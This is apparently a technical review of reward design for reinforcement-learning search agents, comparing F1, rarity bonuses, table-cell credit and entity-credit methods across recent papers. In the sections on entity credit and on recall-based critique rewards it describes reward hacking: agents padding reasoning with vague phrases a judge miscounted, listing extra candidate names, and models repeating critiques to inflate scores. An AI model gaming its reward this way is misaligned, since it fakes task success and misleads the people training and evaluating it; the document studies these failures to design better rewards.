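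## Do agents stop once they have the easy answers?

Some questions have dozens of correct answers, and search agents often give only a few of them. Answer-set F1 may encourage this, because the first few correct answers raise it more than the last few do. But the agents in one comparison missed just as many answers before training. Other results suggest that the difficulty of searching matters more than the shape of the reward.

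### What each further answer adds

Suppose a question has ten reference answers and the agent never lists a wrong one. With *k* correct answers on its list, its answer-set F1 is 2*k*/(*k* + 10). The next correct answer raises this by

$$\frac{20}{(k+10)(k+11)}$$

| Correct answers found | Answer-set F1 | Gain from the latest answer | Reward for the complete set only | Risk worth taking to find one more |
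|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1 | – |

The first answer adds about 3.5 times as much as the tenth. The ratio grows with a longer reference list but never reaches 4.

This alone doesn't make stopping worthwhile. If searching carries no penalty or risk, another correct answer always raises the reward. The agent should stop when the penalty for finding the next answer is larger than the reward it adds. With a penalty of 0.01 per search, for example, the first answer justifies up to 18 searches and the tenth justifies five. If the remaining answers are obscure and take ten searches each, the agent does best by leaving them out.

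Most training rewards don't penalize searches, but a long rollout may exceed its token limit and receive no reward. The last column of the table shows the highest risk of this at which the agent should keep searching, assuming it is otherwise certain to find another answer. This maximum risk falls from 45% when the agent has one answer to 5% when it has nine, because it would then lose a much larger reward.

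GRPO partly cancels the falling value of later answers. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts find nine answers and the other finds all ten. The rewards differ by 0.05, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the rollout with all ten gets an advantage of √15, or 3.87. It would get the same advantage if it had found one answer and the others none. In practice, rollouts also differ in other ways, and larger reward differences can easily outweigh a gain of 0.05.

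If the agent were rewarded only for finding all ten answers, the tenth answer would be worth the full reward, but the agent might never earn it in training. An agent that finds each answer half the time, independently of the others, finds all ten in about one rollout in a thousand, so only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a complete list. An agent that expects to miss one answer also has no reason to look for the other nine.

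Tao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *WebLeaper*, reject the all-or-nothing reward for this reason, since some of their questions have dozens of target entities. They use a weighted F-score, in which a constant *ω* sets the importance of recall:

$$F_\omega = \frac{(1+\omega^2)\,P R}{\omega^2 P + R}$$

Setting *ω* to 1 gives ordinary F1. With *ω* at 2, an agent that finds five of the ten correct answers earns 0.56, and the tenth answer adds 0.08. With *ω* at 0.5, five answers earn 0.83 and the tenth adds 0.02. *KnowCoder-A1* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to query structured databases, starting with *ω* at 0.5 and later switching to ordinary F1. The reward is therefore easy to earn at first, and partial lists get less credit later in training.

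### SPADER's bonus for rare finds

*SPADER* (Shi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that F1 rewards lead agents to stop early. According to the paper, an agent has no extra reason to look for obscure entities because F1 gives every matched entity equal credit, so it stops after finding the prominent ones. For example, an agent asked for all the sites of successful orbital launches in 2021 easily finds Kennedy Space Center but may stop before it reaches Kourou in French Guiana.

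How much a correct answer adds to F1 depends on what is already on the list, not on whether the answer is famous. Agents probably find famous entities first because they appear in more search results.

SPADER adds a reward for each search. A program checks the returned text for reference entities that have not yet appeared in that rollout. If *N* of the 16 rollouts for a question retrieve a given entity, finding it is worth

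$$1 + \frac{4}{N}$$

An entity that every rollout finds is therefore worth 1.25, and one that a single rollout finds is worth 5. The program adds up these values, subtracts 0.01 for the search and divides the result by the number of reference answers. The reward for the final answer is its answer-set F1, or −1 if its format is invalid.

The search rewards can exceed the reward for the answer. If every rollout retrieves all the references, each receives almost 1.25 for searching and at most 1 for its answer. The penalty for searching is very small by comparison, since the reward for finding even the most common entity offsets the penalty for 125 searches.

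SPADER also gives each step of a rollout its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives the whole rollout a single one. For each step, SPADER adds up the rewards from that step onwards, discounting them by 10% per step, and compares the total with the other rollouts' totals at the same step. Rollouts that have already ended count as zero.

Shi and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 12,000 questions from four datasets. QAMPARI questions have at least five answers, and 13 on average. QUEST answers are sets of 2 to 20 Wikipedia entities that meet several conditions. WebQSP answers come from a database of facts, and Mintaka has many kinds of question, including yes-or-no and counting. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. ReAct is a standard prompting method that alternates reasoning with tool use, applied here without any training.

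| Agent | QAMPARI precision | QAMPARI recall | QAMPARI F1 | Mintaka F1 | WebQSP F1 | QUEST F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (untrained) | 0.419 | 0.173 | 0.218 | 0.404 | 0.318 | 0.090 |
| GRPO | 0.423 | 0.182 | 0.226 | 0.504 | 0.290 | 0.104 |
| PPO | 0.410 | 0.256 | 0.279 | 0.550 | 0.336 | 0.109 |
| StepSearch | 0.429 | 0.304 | 0.317 | 0.565 | 0.333 | 0.126 |
| SPADER | 0.474 | 0.312 | 0.343 | 0.611 | 0.388 | 0.127 |
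| SPADER without the rarity bonus | 0.309 | 0.259 | 0.239 | 0.373 | 0.256 | 0.083 |

SPADER had the highest F1 on every dataset, although its lead over StepSearch on QUEST was only 0.001. The other model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a similar result on QAMPARI, with an F1 of 0.241 before training, 0.187 after GRPO and 0.348 with SPADER.

In the last row, only the rarity bonus was removed, so each new entity was worth 1 however many rollouts found it. F1 fell on all four datasets. Even a small bonus seems to prevent most of this drop. On QAMPARI, F1 was 0.331 with a bonus of 1/*N*, 0.343 with 4/*N* and 0.336 with 8/*N*.

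However, the drop doesn't seem to come from early stopping. An agent that stops after finding the easy answers should have low recall but good precision. Without the bonus, recall on QAMPARI fell by 0.053 and precision by 0.165. Precision also fell more than recall on the other three datasets. One of the largest drops in F1 was on Mintaka, whose yes-or-no and counting questions have no obscure answers to miss.

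The run without the bonus also scored below the untrained agent on three of the four datasets, so it may have just been a bad run. Shi and colleagues report no repeat runs. The bonus helped in this comparison, but it isn't clear that it helped by keeping the agent searching for obscure answers.

### Did training cause the low recall?

Before GRPO training, the Qwen3-8B agent already missed more than four-fifths of the reference answers on QAMPARI, with a recall of 0.173 and a precision of 0.419. Training barely changed either, raising recall to 0.182 and precision to 0.423, so the reward didn't cause the low recall, though it also didn't fix it. With Llama, GRPO lowered recall slightly, from 0.202 to 0.180. But precision fell much further, from 0.388 to 0.233, which also doesn't fit an agent that gives a few safe answers and stops.

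The GRPO and PPO agents may not have trained on F1. Shi and colleagues describe these agents' reward as based on "final correctness" without naming a formula, so it could have been answer-set F1 or an all-or-nothing score. The run without the rarity bonus doesn't test F1 alone either, because it still rewards entities found during the search. A direct test would compare F1 with F1 plus a rarity bonus and keep everything else the same.

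The search records offer some evidence that agents stop early. On QAMPARI, the GRPO and untrained agents found few new entities after their first turn, while SPADER kept finding more. But the GRPO agent also used more searches per correct entity than any other method, so wasted searches were part of the problem.

One question asks for the municipalities in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, and the reference list has 75 names. The untrained agent sent three queries at once, listed seven places and stopped, scoring an F1 of 0.05. SPADER sent nine queries over three rounds, starting with general lists and then searching separately for cities, boroughs and townships. It listed 42 places and scored 0.24. A third agent, trained with the rarity bonus but without the fixed credit of 1 per entity, sent 34 queries that mostly reworded earlier ones. It listed five places and scored 0.05.

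The falling value of further answers can't explain why the untrained agent stopped there, and not just because it hadn't trained on any such reward. The scorer accepted two of its seven names, and at that point another correct name would have raised F1 by 0.024, nearly as much as the 0.026 for the very first. (Some of the missing credit is also a matter of wording. The reference list has "Wilkes-Barre city", so exact matching rejects "Wilkes-Barre".)

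### Cells, rows and complete tables

When the answer is a table, an agent can omit whole rows or leave some cells empty. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 200 such tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. One task asks for every Taylor Swift concert between January 2010 and May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. Its reference table has 533 rows.

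The scorer matches the agent's rows to the reference rows by a key column, such as the date, then checks each cell with a fixed rule or a judge model. *Item F1* treats each cell as a separate answer. *Row F1* counts a row as correct only if every cell in it is correct. The *success rate* is the share of tables with nothing missing, wrong or added.

Item F1 can rise while row F1 falls. If a reference table has 30 rows and six columns, an agent might give 20 rows, five of them with one wrong cell each. The agent gets 115 of its 120 cells right, and the reference has 180, so item F1 is 0.77. Fifteen rows are fully correct, so row F1 is 0.60. If the agent then adds five more rows with one wrong cell each, item F1 rises to 0.85 and row F1 falls to 0.55, and the table still counts as a failure.

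An agent needs extremely high accuracy on each cell to get a whole table right. If it has a 99% chance of getting each cell right, independently of the others, it will get a 180-cell table completely right only 16% of the time. The English reference tables average about 940 cells, and an agent would need a cell accuracy of about 99.93% to get a table of that size completely right half the time.

In *WideSearch* (2025), Wong et al. tested OpenAI's o3 as a single agent and found an item F1 of 52.6%, a row F1 of 34.0% and a success rate of 4.5%. The best system in that paper completed 5.1% of the tables, and the conference version gives an updated figure of 7%. People working alone on 20 of the tasks, with no time limit, reached an item F1 of 82.4%, a row F1 of 69.2% and a success rate of 20%.

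The gap between getting individual cells right and getting whole tables right remains even when a model gets many attempts. Wong and colleagues ran the open model Kimi K2 on each task up to 128 times and kept the best score. Item F1 approached 80%, but the model produced a perfect table at least once on fewer than 20% of tasks.

Recall was lower than precision for every system Wong and colleagues tested. For instance, 62.8% of the cells o3 gave were correct, but it found only 49.8% of the cells in the reference tables. (Partially correct responses on DeepSearchQA often have the same kind of omission.) When Wong and colleagues read the agents' reasoning, they found that many gave up after one failed search. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the GDP growth of every country in sub-Saharan Africa, it made one broad search and found figures for the region as a whole. It never searched for individual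 countries before reporting that it couldn't complete the table.

These tests compare finished models, so they can't link that behaviour to a training reward. Results in *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) suggest that some agents lose track of what is missing. The system keeps a shared record of the empty cells and sends agents to fill them. On WideSearch, taking the best of three runs, its item recall was 79.7%, compared with 70.2% for a single ReAct agent, while precision was almost the same (83.9% and 82.9%). The system achieved this without reinforcement learning, but its row F1 was 56.5%, far below its item F1 of 80.3%.

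*DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a score for the columns that identify each row, which helps separate missing rows from wrong details. On its harder tables, Gemini 2.5 Pro without search tools scored 45.3% on these columns, 32.1% on item F1 and 15.4% on row F1. It therefore lost many points by failing to identify the right entities, and additional points by failing to fill in their details correctly.

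### Training on credit for cells

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WideSeek-R1*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to fill in tables. A lead agent divides the task among as many as ten subagents at a time, which search and read pages in parallel. The lead agent and subagents all use the same model. For comparison, they trained a single agent on the same mixture of data, half machine-made table tasks and half ordinary questions. The typical training table had 30 rows and six columns.

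A table in a valid format earned

$$R = \text{item } F_1 + 0.1 + 0.05\cdot[\text{opened a page}] - \text{length penalty}$$

The bracket is 1 if the system used its page-reading tool at least once and 0 otherwise. The length penalty was at most 0.1 and applied only to long responses. Responses with an invalid format earned zero. The reward included neither row F1 nor complete success. The table shows the average WideSearch scores before and after training.

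| System | Item F1 | Row F1 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 20.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Single agent, trained | 28.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Lead agent and subagents, untrained | 31.2% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Lead agent and subagents, trained | 40.0% | 15.3% | 0.4% |

All three scores rose, and row F1 roughly doubled in both settings, so giving credit for cells didn't lead these systems to collect scattered facts at the expense of complete rows. But complete tables remained extremely rare. A success rate of 0.4% means three perfect tables in 800 attempts, with four attempts at each of 200 tasks.

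Item F1 gives the agent little reason to finish a nearly perfect table. Correcting the last wrong cell out of 180 raises the score by less than 0.006 but turns a failure into a success. That can't be the main obstacle for WideSeek-R1, though, since its item F1 of 40% is far below that of a nearly perfect table.

Tao and colleagues' results are also encouraging for giving credit for individual entities. Reinforcement learning raised their agent's item F1 on WideSearch from 45.4% to 48.5%, its row F1 from 23.0% to 31.0% and its success rate from 1.5% to 4.0%. Their training also included other questions with conventional rewards, so the weighted F-score may not explain all of the improvement. Rewarding row F1 or complete tables might have produced a larger number of complete tables, but neither team trained a comparable agent that way.

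Training changed the two WideSeek-R1 systems' search habits in opposite directions. With subagents, the average number of searches rose from 23.3 to 83.9 per task, while the single agent's fell from 5.3 to 3.6. Both had trained with item F1, so the falling value of further cells can't by itself explain why one searched less. A likelier reason is that the single agent has to fit everything it retrieves into one context, where each search leaves less room for the rest of the task. Subagents each have their own context, so extra searches cost the lead agent much less. (The single agent didn't simply stop sooner, either. It opened 4.9 pages per task after training, up from 0.8, so its total number of searches and page visits rose.)

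Xu and colleagues also noticed that the trained system with subagents sometimes gave a stock reply such as "I can't solve this problem" when its offline copy of Wikipedia lacked the information. The reward doesn't encourage such replies, since a correctly formatted table would have received at least 0.1 for its format even with no correct cells.

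## Does credit for entities found along the way help?

Even a question with a single short answer, rather than a list or table, can take several steps. Credit for intermediate entities rewards an agent for identifying DiCaprio and *Titanic*, as in Zhao and colleagues' example, even if it then names the wrong director.

In several experiments, giving credit for entities found along the way trained a better search agent. Another experiment found no benefit, and a re-run of the best-known method gave mixed results.

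### Reasoning, retrieved pages and the final response

A scoring program can look for the entities in the agent's own reasoning, in the pages its searches return, or in its final response. These can give different results for the same rollout:

| What happened to *Titanic* | Retrieved pages | Reasoning | Final response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search result mentioned it, but the agent overlooked it | Credit | None | None |
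| The agent guessed it from memory | None | Credit | None |
| The agent read about it and used it, but left it out of the response | Credit | Credit | None |
| The agent read about it, used it and explained it in the response | Credit | Credit | Credit |

Zhao and colleagues used existing rollouts to compare counting entities only in the agent's reasoning with counting them anywhere in the rollout, including the search results. Many more failed attempts got a high match rate under the second method, often because a search result contained a key entity that the agent never mentioned in its reasoning. They therefore count only entities in the reasoning.

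*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) bases this credit on the final response. A judge model looks for each hidden entity by name and checks that the cited pages support the facts about it and that those facts connect to the answer. Only correct answers can earn the credit, so it is a bonus for good evidence and gives nothing to an answer that is nearly right.

### What E-GRPO achieved

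Zhao and colleagues' method, Entity-aware GRPO (E-GRPO), uses the entity match rate described earlier and sets the weight *α* for wrong answers to 0.3. If the best rollout names both DiCaprio and *Titanic*, a rollout with a wrong answer earns 0.3 for naming both and 0.15 for naming one.

Two question generators supplied the entities. The first generator's list contains every name it replaced or altered. The second builds a question from a small graph of linked facts, and its list contains every entity in that graph.

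A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions, with eight rollouts per question. One 7B agent, which searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, averaged 64.2% on seven question-answering benchmarks with entity credit, compared with 61.4% with plain GRPO and 60.2% before reinforcement learning. In tests on the live web, the same agents averaged 67.8% with entity credit, 66.2% with plain GRPO and 64.7% before reinforcement learning.

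They also trained agents on the live web and tested them on four harder benchmarks. BrowseComp asks for facts that are difficult to find online, and BrowseComp-ZH is its Chinese counterpart. GAIA has tasks for a general assistant, and xbench-DeepSearch has difficult search questions in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues later re-ran E-GRPO as a baseline for their own method, using different Qwen models and training questions. The table shows how many percentage points E-GRPO gained or lost against plain GRPO in each study.

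| Benchmark | Zhao and colleagues, 7B | Zhao and colleagues, 30B | Zhang and colleagues, 4B | Zhang and colleagues, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | +3.9 | +0.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | +1.3 | +1.4 | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| BrowseComp | +3.0 | +0.6 | −1.4 | −2.9 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | +0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 | −7.0 |

In the original study, every difference is positive, but those at 30B are small. This version of GAIA has 103 questions, so a difference of 0.9 points is about one question. The 7B agent gained more when it had three attempts at each task. With entity credit, the share of GAIA tasks it solved at least once rose from 44.7% to 51.5%, while it stayed at 44.7% with plain GRPO.

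The re-run's results agree on GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch but not on the two BrowseComp tests. The re-run limited each rollout to 64,000 tokens, the same as in training. With twice that limit, E-GRPO was ahead of GRPO on average at both sizes, though it still trailed slightly on BrowseComp. Researchers may also tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, and Zhang and colleagues' method beat both E-GRPO and GRPO on all four benchmarks. Even so, the 7-point loss is larger than any gain in the table.

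### The weight cancels when every answer is wrong

The constant *α* is supposed to keep entity credit in its place, well below the reward for a correct answer. In a group with no correct answer, it has no effect. Every reward is then *α* times a match rate, so GRPO's division removes it:

$$A_i = \frac{\alpha\hat\gamma_i - \text{mean}(\alpha\hat\gamma)}{\text{std}(\alpha\hat\gamma)} = \frac{\hat\gamma_i - \text{mean}(\hat\gamma)}{\text{std}(\hat\gamma)}$$

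An *α* of 0.01 gives the same update as an *α* of 0.5. On these questions, the agent trains purely to name entities. Suppose all eight rollouts are wrong and one of them names a single entity out of ten, while the rest name none. That rollout gets an advantage of √7, or 2.65, exactly what a lone correct answer among eight would get. (This is the same amplification that lets one shared word count as much as a correct answer under token F1.)

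In practice, GRPO programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) derive the exact expression for a similar reward in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. In that expression, the weight matters only if it is so small that this constant has a noticeable effect.

The weight does matter in mixed groups. Take a group of eight with *k* correct answers, where one wrong rollout names every entity and the other wrong ones name none. The near miss gets a positive advantage if

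$$\alpha > \frac{k}{7}$$

With *α* at 0.3, this happens when one or two of the rollouts are correct. With *α* at 0.5, it also happens when three are, so the larger weight reinforces wrong answers to questions the agent can already answer fairly often.

Zhao and colleagues found that scores on the four harder benchmarks rose as *α* went from 0 to 0.3, then fell on most of them at 0.5. They suggest that too strong a bonus distracts the agent from answering correctly. Since all-wrong groups produce the same update at 0.3 and 0.5, any harm from the larger weight must start in the mixed groups.

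In the other experiment, *α* fell steadily from 0.3 to zero over the first 60 of 80 training steps. The results barely changed, with GAIA at 48.2% instead of 48.5% and xbench-DeepSearch at 47.3% instead of 46.7%. But in groups where every answer was wrong, the gradual reduction had no effect until *α* reached zero at step 60, when the credit switched off.

Huang and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how often entity credit becomes the only training signal, although their credit was for retrieved evidence. In 183 of the 768 groups of five rollouts they examined, every answer had an F1 of zero. The retrieval credit differed between rollouts in only 35 of those 183. In the other 148, all five rollouts earned the same credit, presumably none in most cases, so there was still nothing to learn from. Retrieval credit was therefore the only training signal in under 5% of all groups. Harder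 questions and larger groups could raise that share considerably, and Zhao and colleagues don't report it for their own runs.

### Could an agent profit by listing candidates in its reasoning?

The entity match rate is a form of recall, so it doesn't penalize wrong names. An agent that can't tell which of three actors won the award for *The Revenant* can mention all three and still get credit for DiCaprio. As with a list of final answers scored by recall alone, adding another candidate can raise the score but can't lower it, as long as the agent has room.

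The usual safeguard is to reward a correct answer far more than any number of entity mentions. This stops the agent from giving up a likely correct answer to collect entity credit. It doesn't discourage listing entities, because an agent can mention ten actors in its reasoning and still submit its best answer.

Zhao and colleagues ran into one kind of reward hacking in preliminary experiments, where a language model decided whether the reasoning mentioned each entity. The agent learned to pad its reasoning with vaguely relevant phrases that contained none of the entities but that the model still counted as mentions. This was one of their reasons for requiring the exact name. Exact matching rules out vague phrases, but an agent can still get credit by listing real names if one of them is right.

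One of their published rollouts shows how easily this could happen. The question describes a naval officer who led a polar expedition, and the answer is Karl Weyprecht. The entities to find are *Tegetthoff* (his ship), the International Polar Year and the Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal. An agent trained with plain GRPO wrongly answered Julius von Payer, the expedition's other leader. While planning a search, it had raised the possibility that Payer won either the Founder's Medal or the Patron's Medal. The exact-match rule would count the Founder's Medal as found, although the agent later concluded that Payer had won the Patron's Medal. The ship's name would also count, so this wrong answer would get credit for two of the three entities.

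That agent had never trained on entity credit, so it had no incentive to mention both medals. Weighing up possibilities is a normal part of reasoning, so the credit could strengthen the habit without anyone noticing. Zhao and colleagues report that E-GRPO agents named more of the listed entities and used fewer searches and page visits than GRPO agents. They don't report how many wrong names the agents mentioned or whether the reasoning grew longer, so it is still unclear whether the credit has this effect.

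One experiment used a more generous matcher. A language model wrote 5 to 10 variants of each entity's name, such as abbreviations and alternative spellings, and a match with any of them counted. The 30B agent improved by 0.3 to 0.7 points on three benchmarks and stayed level on BrowseComp. Accepting more names also makes lucky matches more likely, but these scores show no sign of harm.

### When the credit comes from retrieved pages

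Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, tried entity credit on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found no benefit. They gave failed rollouts a bonus of *λ* times the share of the question's entities that appeared in the retrieved snippets and pages. A small ranking model decided whether each entity was there. They intended to cap the total reward at 1. (Their printed formula takes the maximum of the reward and 1 where it must mean the minimum. As printed, every rollout would earn at least 1.)

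| Benchmark | No bonus (*λ* = 0) | *λ* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 40.9% | 39.6% | 37.5% |

With *λ* at 0.9, the average training reward was about 0.2 higher than without the bonus, but accuracy was about the same. Failed rollouts received credit for pages that contained the right names.

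InfoAgent offers two possible explanations. One is that the bonus goes to the whole rollout, so it doesn't clearly reward the search that found an entity. The other is that the training questions may have been easy enough that rewarding correct answers taught the agent most of what it needed.

Their choice of questions supports the second explanation. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in one to three of four attempts. At a success rate of 25%, all eight rollouts in a group fail about 10% of the time, and at 50% they all fail only 0.4% of the time. So there were few all-wrong groups for the bonus to help with. Zhao and colleagues don't describe filtering questions this way. The first explanation can't be sufficient, because E-GRPO also gives its credit to the whole rollout.

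The weights were also much larger than E-GRPO's. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, one is wrong but retrieved every entity, and three are wrong and retrieved none. With *λ* at 0.9, the wrong rollout that retrieved every entity gets about three-quarters of the advantage of a correct answer. With a weight of 0.3, its advantage would be negative. Zhao and colleagues' own results got worse at 0.5, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to.

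*S³-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) had more success with retrieved pages. Its reward is even simpler, averaging exact match with the share of the reference documents that the agent retrieved. The agent reached 31.7% exact match on MuSiQue and found 60.5% of the documents, compared with 25.4% and 53.8% for a Search-R1 agent trained on the same MuSiQue questions. However, the researchers also changed how the algorithm limits its updates, which made training much more stable, so it isn't clear how much the reward contributed. Oddly, the reward also gives a wrong answer with every document retrieved 0.5, the same as a correct answer with none.

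### Crediting the search that found the evidence

Huang and colleagues tested the InfoAgent researchers' first explanation by varying only the retrieval credit. In every condition, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the same 14,000 questions and rewarded answers by token F1.

They compared three ways to measure what a search had found. *Evidence coverage* is the share of a question's steps for which the agent has retrieved the supporting passages. A stricter version counts a step only if the agent has also retrieved the evidence for all the steps before it. For example, one question asks for the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. An agent found passages about the king and about his father's dynasty, but none identifying the two men as father and son. The agent gets two-thirds of the credit under the first measure and one-third under the second. The third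 measure only checks whether a retrieved document contains the reference answer.

They then added the credit in two ways. The first gave the whole rollout a bonus of up to 0.25. The second compared each search with those that other rollouts made at the same step, and adjusted the advantage of only the words in that query. The table shows the average F1 over seven benchmarks.

| Measure of retrieval | Credit to the whole rollout | Credit to the search |
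|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Evidence coverage | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Coverage with earlier steps required | 52.8% | 53.0% |
| Document contains the reference answer | 52.7% | 53.5% |

Crediting the search did better under all three measures, although the difference was negligible for the stricter measure. In a further test, the researchers shuffled the credits among searches at the same step, so that a search often received credit for what another had found. The evidence coverage score fell from 54.3% to 52.2%, and the answer check score fell from 53.5% to 50.4%, lower than in the run with no retrieval credit.

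Partial credit is usually justified as a way to get a training signal from groups where all the rewards are equal. When Huang and colleagues gave the search-level coverage credit only in those groups, the average was 52.1%. It was 54.0% when they gave the credit only in the other groups, and 54.3% when they gave it in all groups. Most of the benefit therefore came from questions where the answer reward was already providing a signal. Huang and colleagues note that the comparison isn't quite fair, because each restriction also reduces the total amount of credit.

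On a separate set of 1,200 questions, the agent with search-level coverage credit found 32.0% of the evidence on average, up from 27.5%, with almost the same number of searches. Given the same amount of evidence, it answered about as well as the agent without the credit. The training seems to have improved its queries without changing how it uses the results.

Huang and colleagues report one score per condition, on benchmarks they had also used during development. All six versions with retrieval credit beat the version without it, but the comparisons share one baseline run, so they are weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be. In Jayadas and colleagues' experiment, changing only the random seed moved scores by 3 to 5 points, as much as any gain in the table.

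### Credit by distance from the answer

*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives more credit to entities closer to the answer. Each training question comes with a graph of related entities. An entity *d* links from the answer is worth 2<sup>−*d*</sup>, so the answer is worth 1, its neighbours 0.5 and their neighbours 0.25. If the question is where the director of *Inception* was born, the answer is London, and Christopher Nolan, one link away, is worth 0.5.

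The agent earns this amount when a search first returns the entity, and again when the agent first mentions it in its reasoning. A mention counts only after a search has returned the entity, so guesses from memory earn nothing. The agent could still repeat every name on a page, since irrelevant names carry no penalty.

The program converts these amounts into a score *s<sub>t</sub>* between −1 and 1 for each step, by comparing the step with the others in the same rollout. It then adjusts the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage, *A*:

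$$A_t = A + 0.5\,|A|\,s_t$$

The result always lies between 0.5*A* and 1.5*A*. Training still makes a good search in a failed rollout less likely, but the penalty can be as small as a third of that for a bad search. If every rollout in the group has the same outcome reward, *A* is zero and so is the entity credit. The agent therefore can't be trained on finding entities alone, but it also learns nothing from questions where all its attempts fail.

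| Agent | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, GRPO | 19.7% | 4.3% | 20.0% | 51.5% |
| 8B, full graph credit | 22.2% | 4.9% | 22.0% | 52.4% |
| 8B, credit for retrieved entities only | 17.0% | 3.4% | 21.0% | 45.6% |
| 8B, credit for mentioned entities only | 16.6% | 3.5% | 21.0% | 52.4% |
| 30B, GRPO | 33.2% | 14.9% | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| 30B, full graph credit | 45.7% | 42.8% | 75.0% | 70.9% |

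Most of the gain on BrowseComp at 30B, from 14.9% to 42.8%, comes from the GRPO agent failing on very long rollouts. In that comparison, each rollout could use up to 128,000 tokens. With half that limit, the GRPO agent scored 34.2% and the agent with graph credit scored 37.3%. On BrowseComp-ZH, halving the limit narrows the gap from 12.5 points to 5.9. Coping with long rollouts is a real advantage, but a different one from finding better evidence.

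The 8B gains are small and fragile. The agent did worse than plain GRPO on both BrowseComp tests when either half of the credit was removed. It also did worse than GRPO on BrowseComp and GAIA when Liu and colleagues doubled the 0.5 in the formula, or when they gave every entity equal credit regardless of distance. When they made the answer wrong in 10% of the graphs, the advantage over GRPO disappeared on both benchmarks they tested. All their test results come from single runs, so some of this variation may be noise.

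In *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a judge model identifies the first search result that supports each fact needed to answer a question, and the search that returned it gets the credit. The method compares searches made when the agents had already found the same facts, or the same number of facts if there are too few exact matches. Unlike the graph method, it gives credit even when every answer is wrong. Averaged over five benchmarks, the score rose from 27.3% with GRPO to 32.3% for a 4B model, and from 30.6% to 34.3% for a 30B model, so the smaller model gained more.

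Luo and colleagues also measured how much of the required evidence the agent found in rollouts from before this training. The median was 42% for correct rollouts and 26% for incorrect ones. In the typical correct rollout, then, the agent had not found support for more than half of the listed facts. Some of those facts may be clues that a capable agent can skip, and credit for them rewards thoroughness more than answering the question.

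### When does it help?

The evidence is strongest for crediting the particular search that found something new. Huang and colleagues' shuffling test supports this most directly, and Luo and colleagues' gains and SPADER's success with rewards for each search also support it. Crediting the whole rollout has a weaker record, with modest gains in the runs by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, mixed results in the re-run of E-GRPO, and no gains for InfoAgent.

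A small weight seems safer than a large one, at least in groups that contain a correct answer. InfoAgent had both large weights and fairly easy questions, so we can't tell from its failure which mattered more. A run of E-GRPO with *α* at 0.01 would help separate the two effects, because it would leave the updates in all-wrong groups unchanged and nearly remove the entity credit in all other groups.

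## Which changes to the reward remove these incentives, and what do they cost?

Containment match and the entity match rate both measure recall, so an agent can raise them by adding more names or text. The obvious fix is to measure precision too. Two papers from 2026 tested this on longer pieces of writing. It worked well, but the model could still raise its score somewhat in other ways.

### From recall to F1

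*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to critique two responses to the same prompt and then pick the better one. Rewarding only the choice gives a weak signal, because a guess is right half the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response, its critiques were still flawed 26% of the time.

They therefore added a reward for making the same points as a human critic. Another language model extracts the points from both critiques and compares them. To choose how to score the match, they tested several scores on 49 critiques they had labelled as sound or flawed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared all the points, recall agreed with their labels 94% of the time, F1 86% and precision 80%. When it compared only the main points, recall and F1 both agreed 92% of the time.

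Recall was thus at least as good as F1 at measuring existing critiques, but it failed as a training reward because the model learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its reward and lowered its benchmark scores. A test on existing critiques couldn't have revealed this, because the model that wrote them had presumably never been trained on recall.

Wang and colleagues switched to F1, but long training runs still eventually failed. The model learned to repeat the same critique, so its responses became extremely long and the reward for critiques kept rising, even as it got worse at picking the better response. The researchers then told the comparing model to check for repeated arguments before scoring.

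They give no figures for either episode and don't explain how the repeats raised the score. The F1 runs also used a second, learned reward model for examples that had no human critique, so the repeats may have earned undeserved reward from that model rather than from F1.

### Why duplicates have to be merged

Repetition raises F1 if the scorer counts each copy of a correct point as a separate correct point. Suppose the human critic made four points and the model also makes four, two of which match the critic's. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Wang and colleagues give the bonus only when F1 is above 0.5, so this response gets no bonus.

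Now the model repeats one of the matching critiques. There are three ways to count the copy:

| Treatment of the copy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another correct critique | 3/5 | 2/4 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Merged with the original | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0.50 | No |
| A surplus critique that matches nothing | 2/5 | 2/4 | 0.44 | No |

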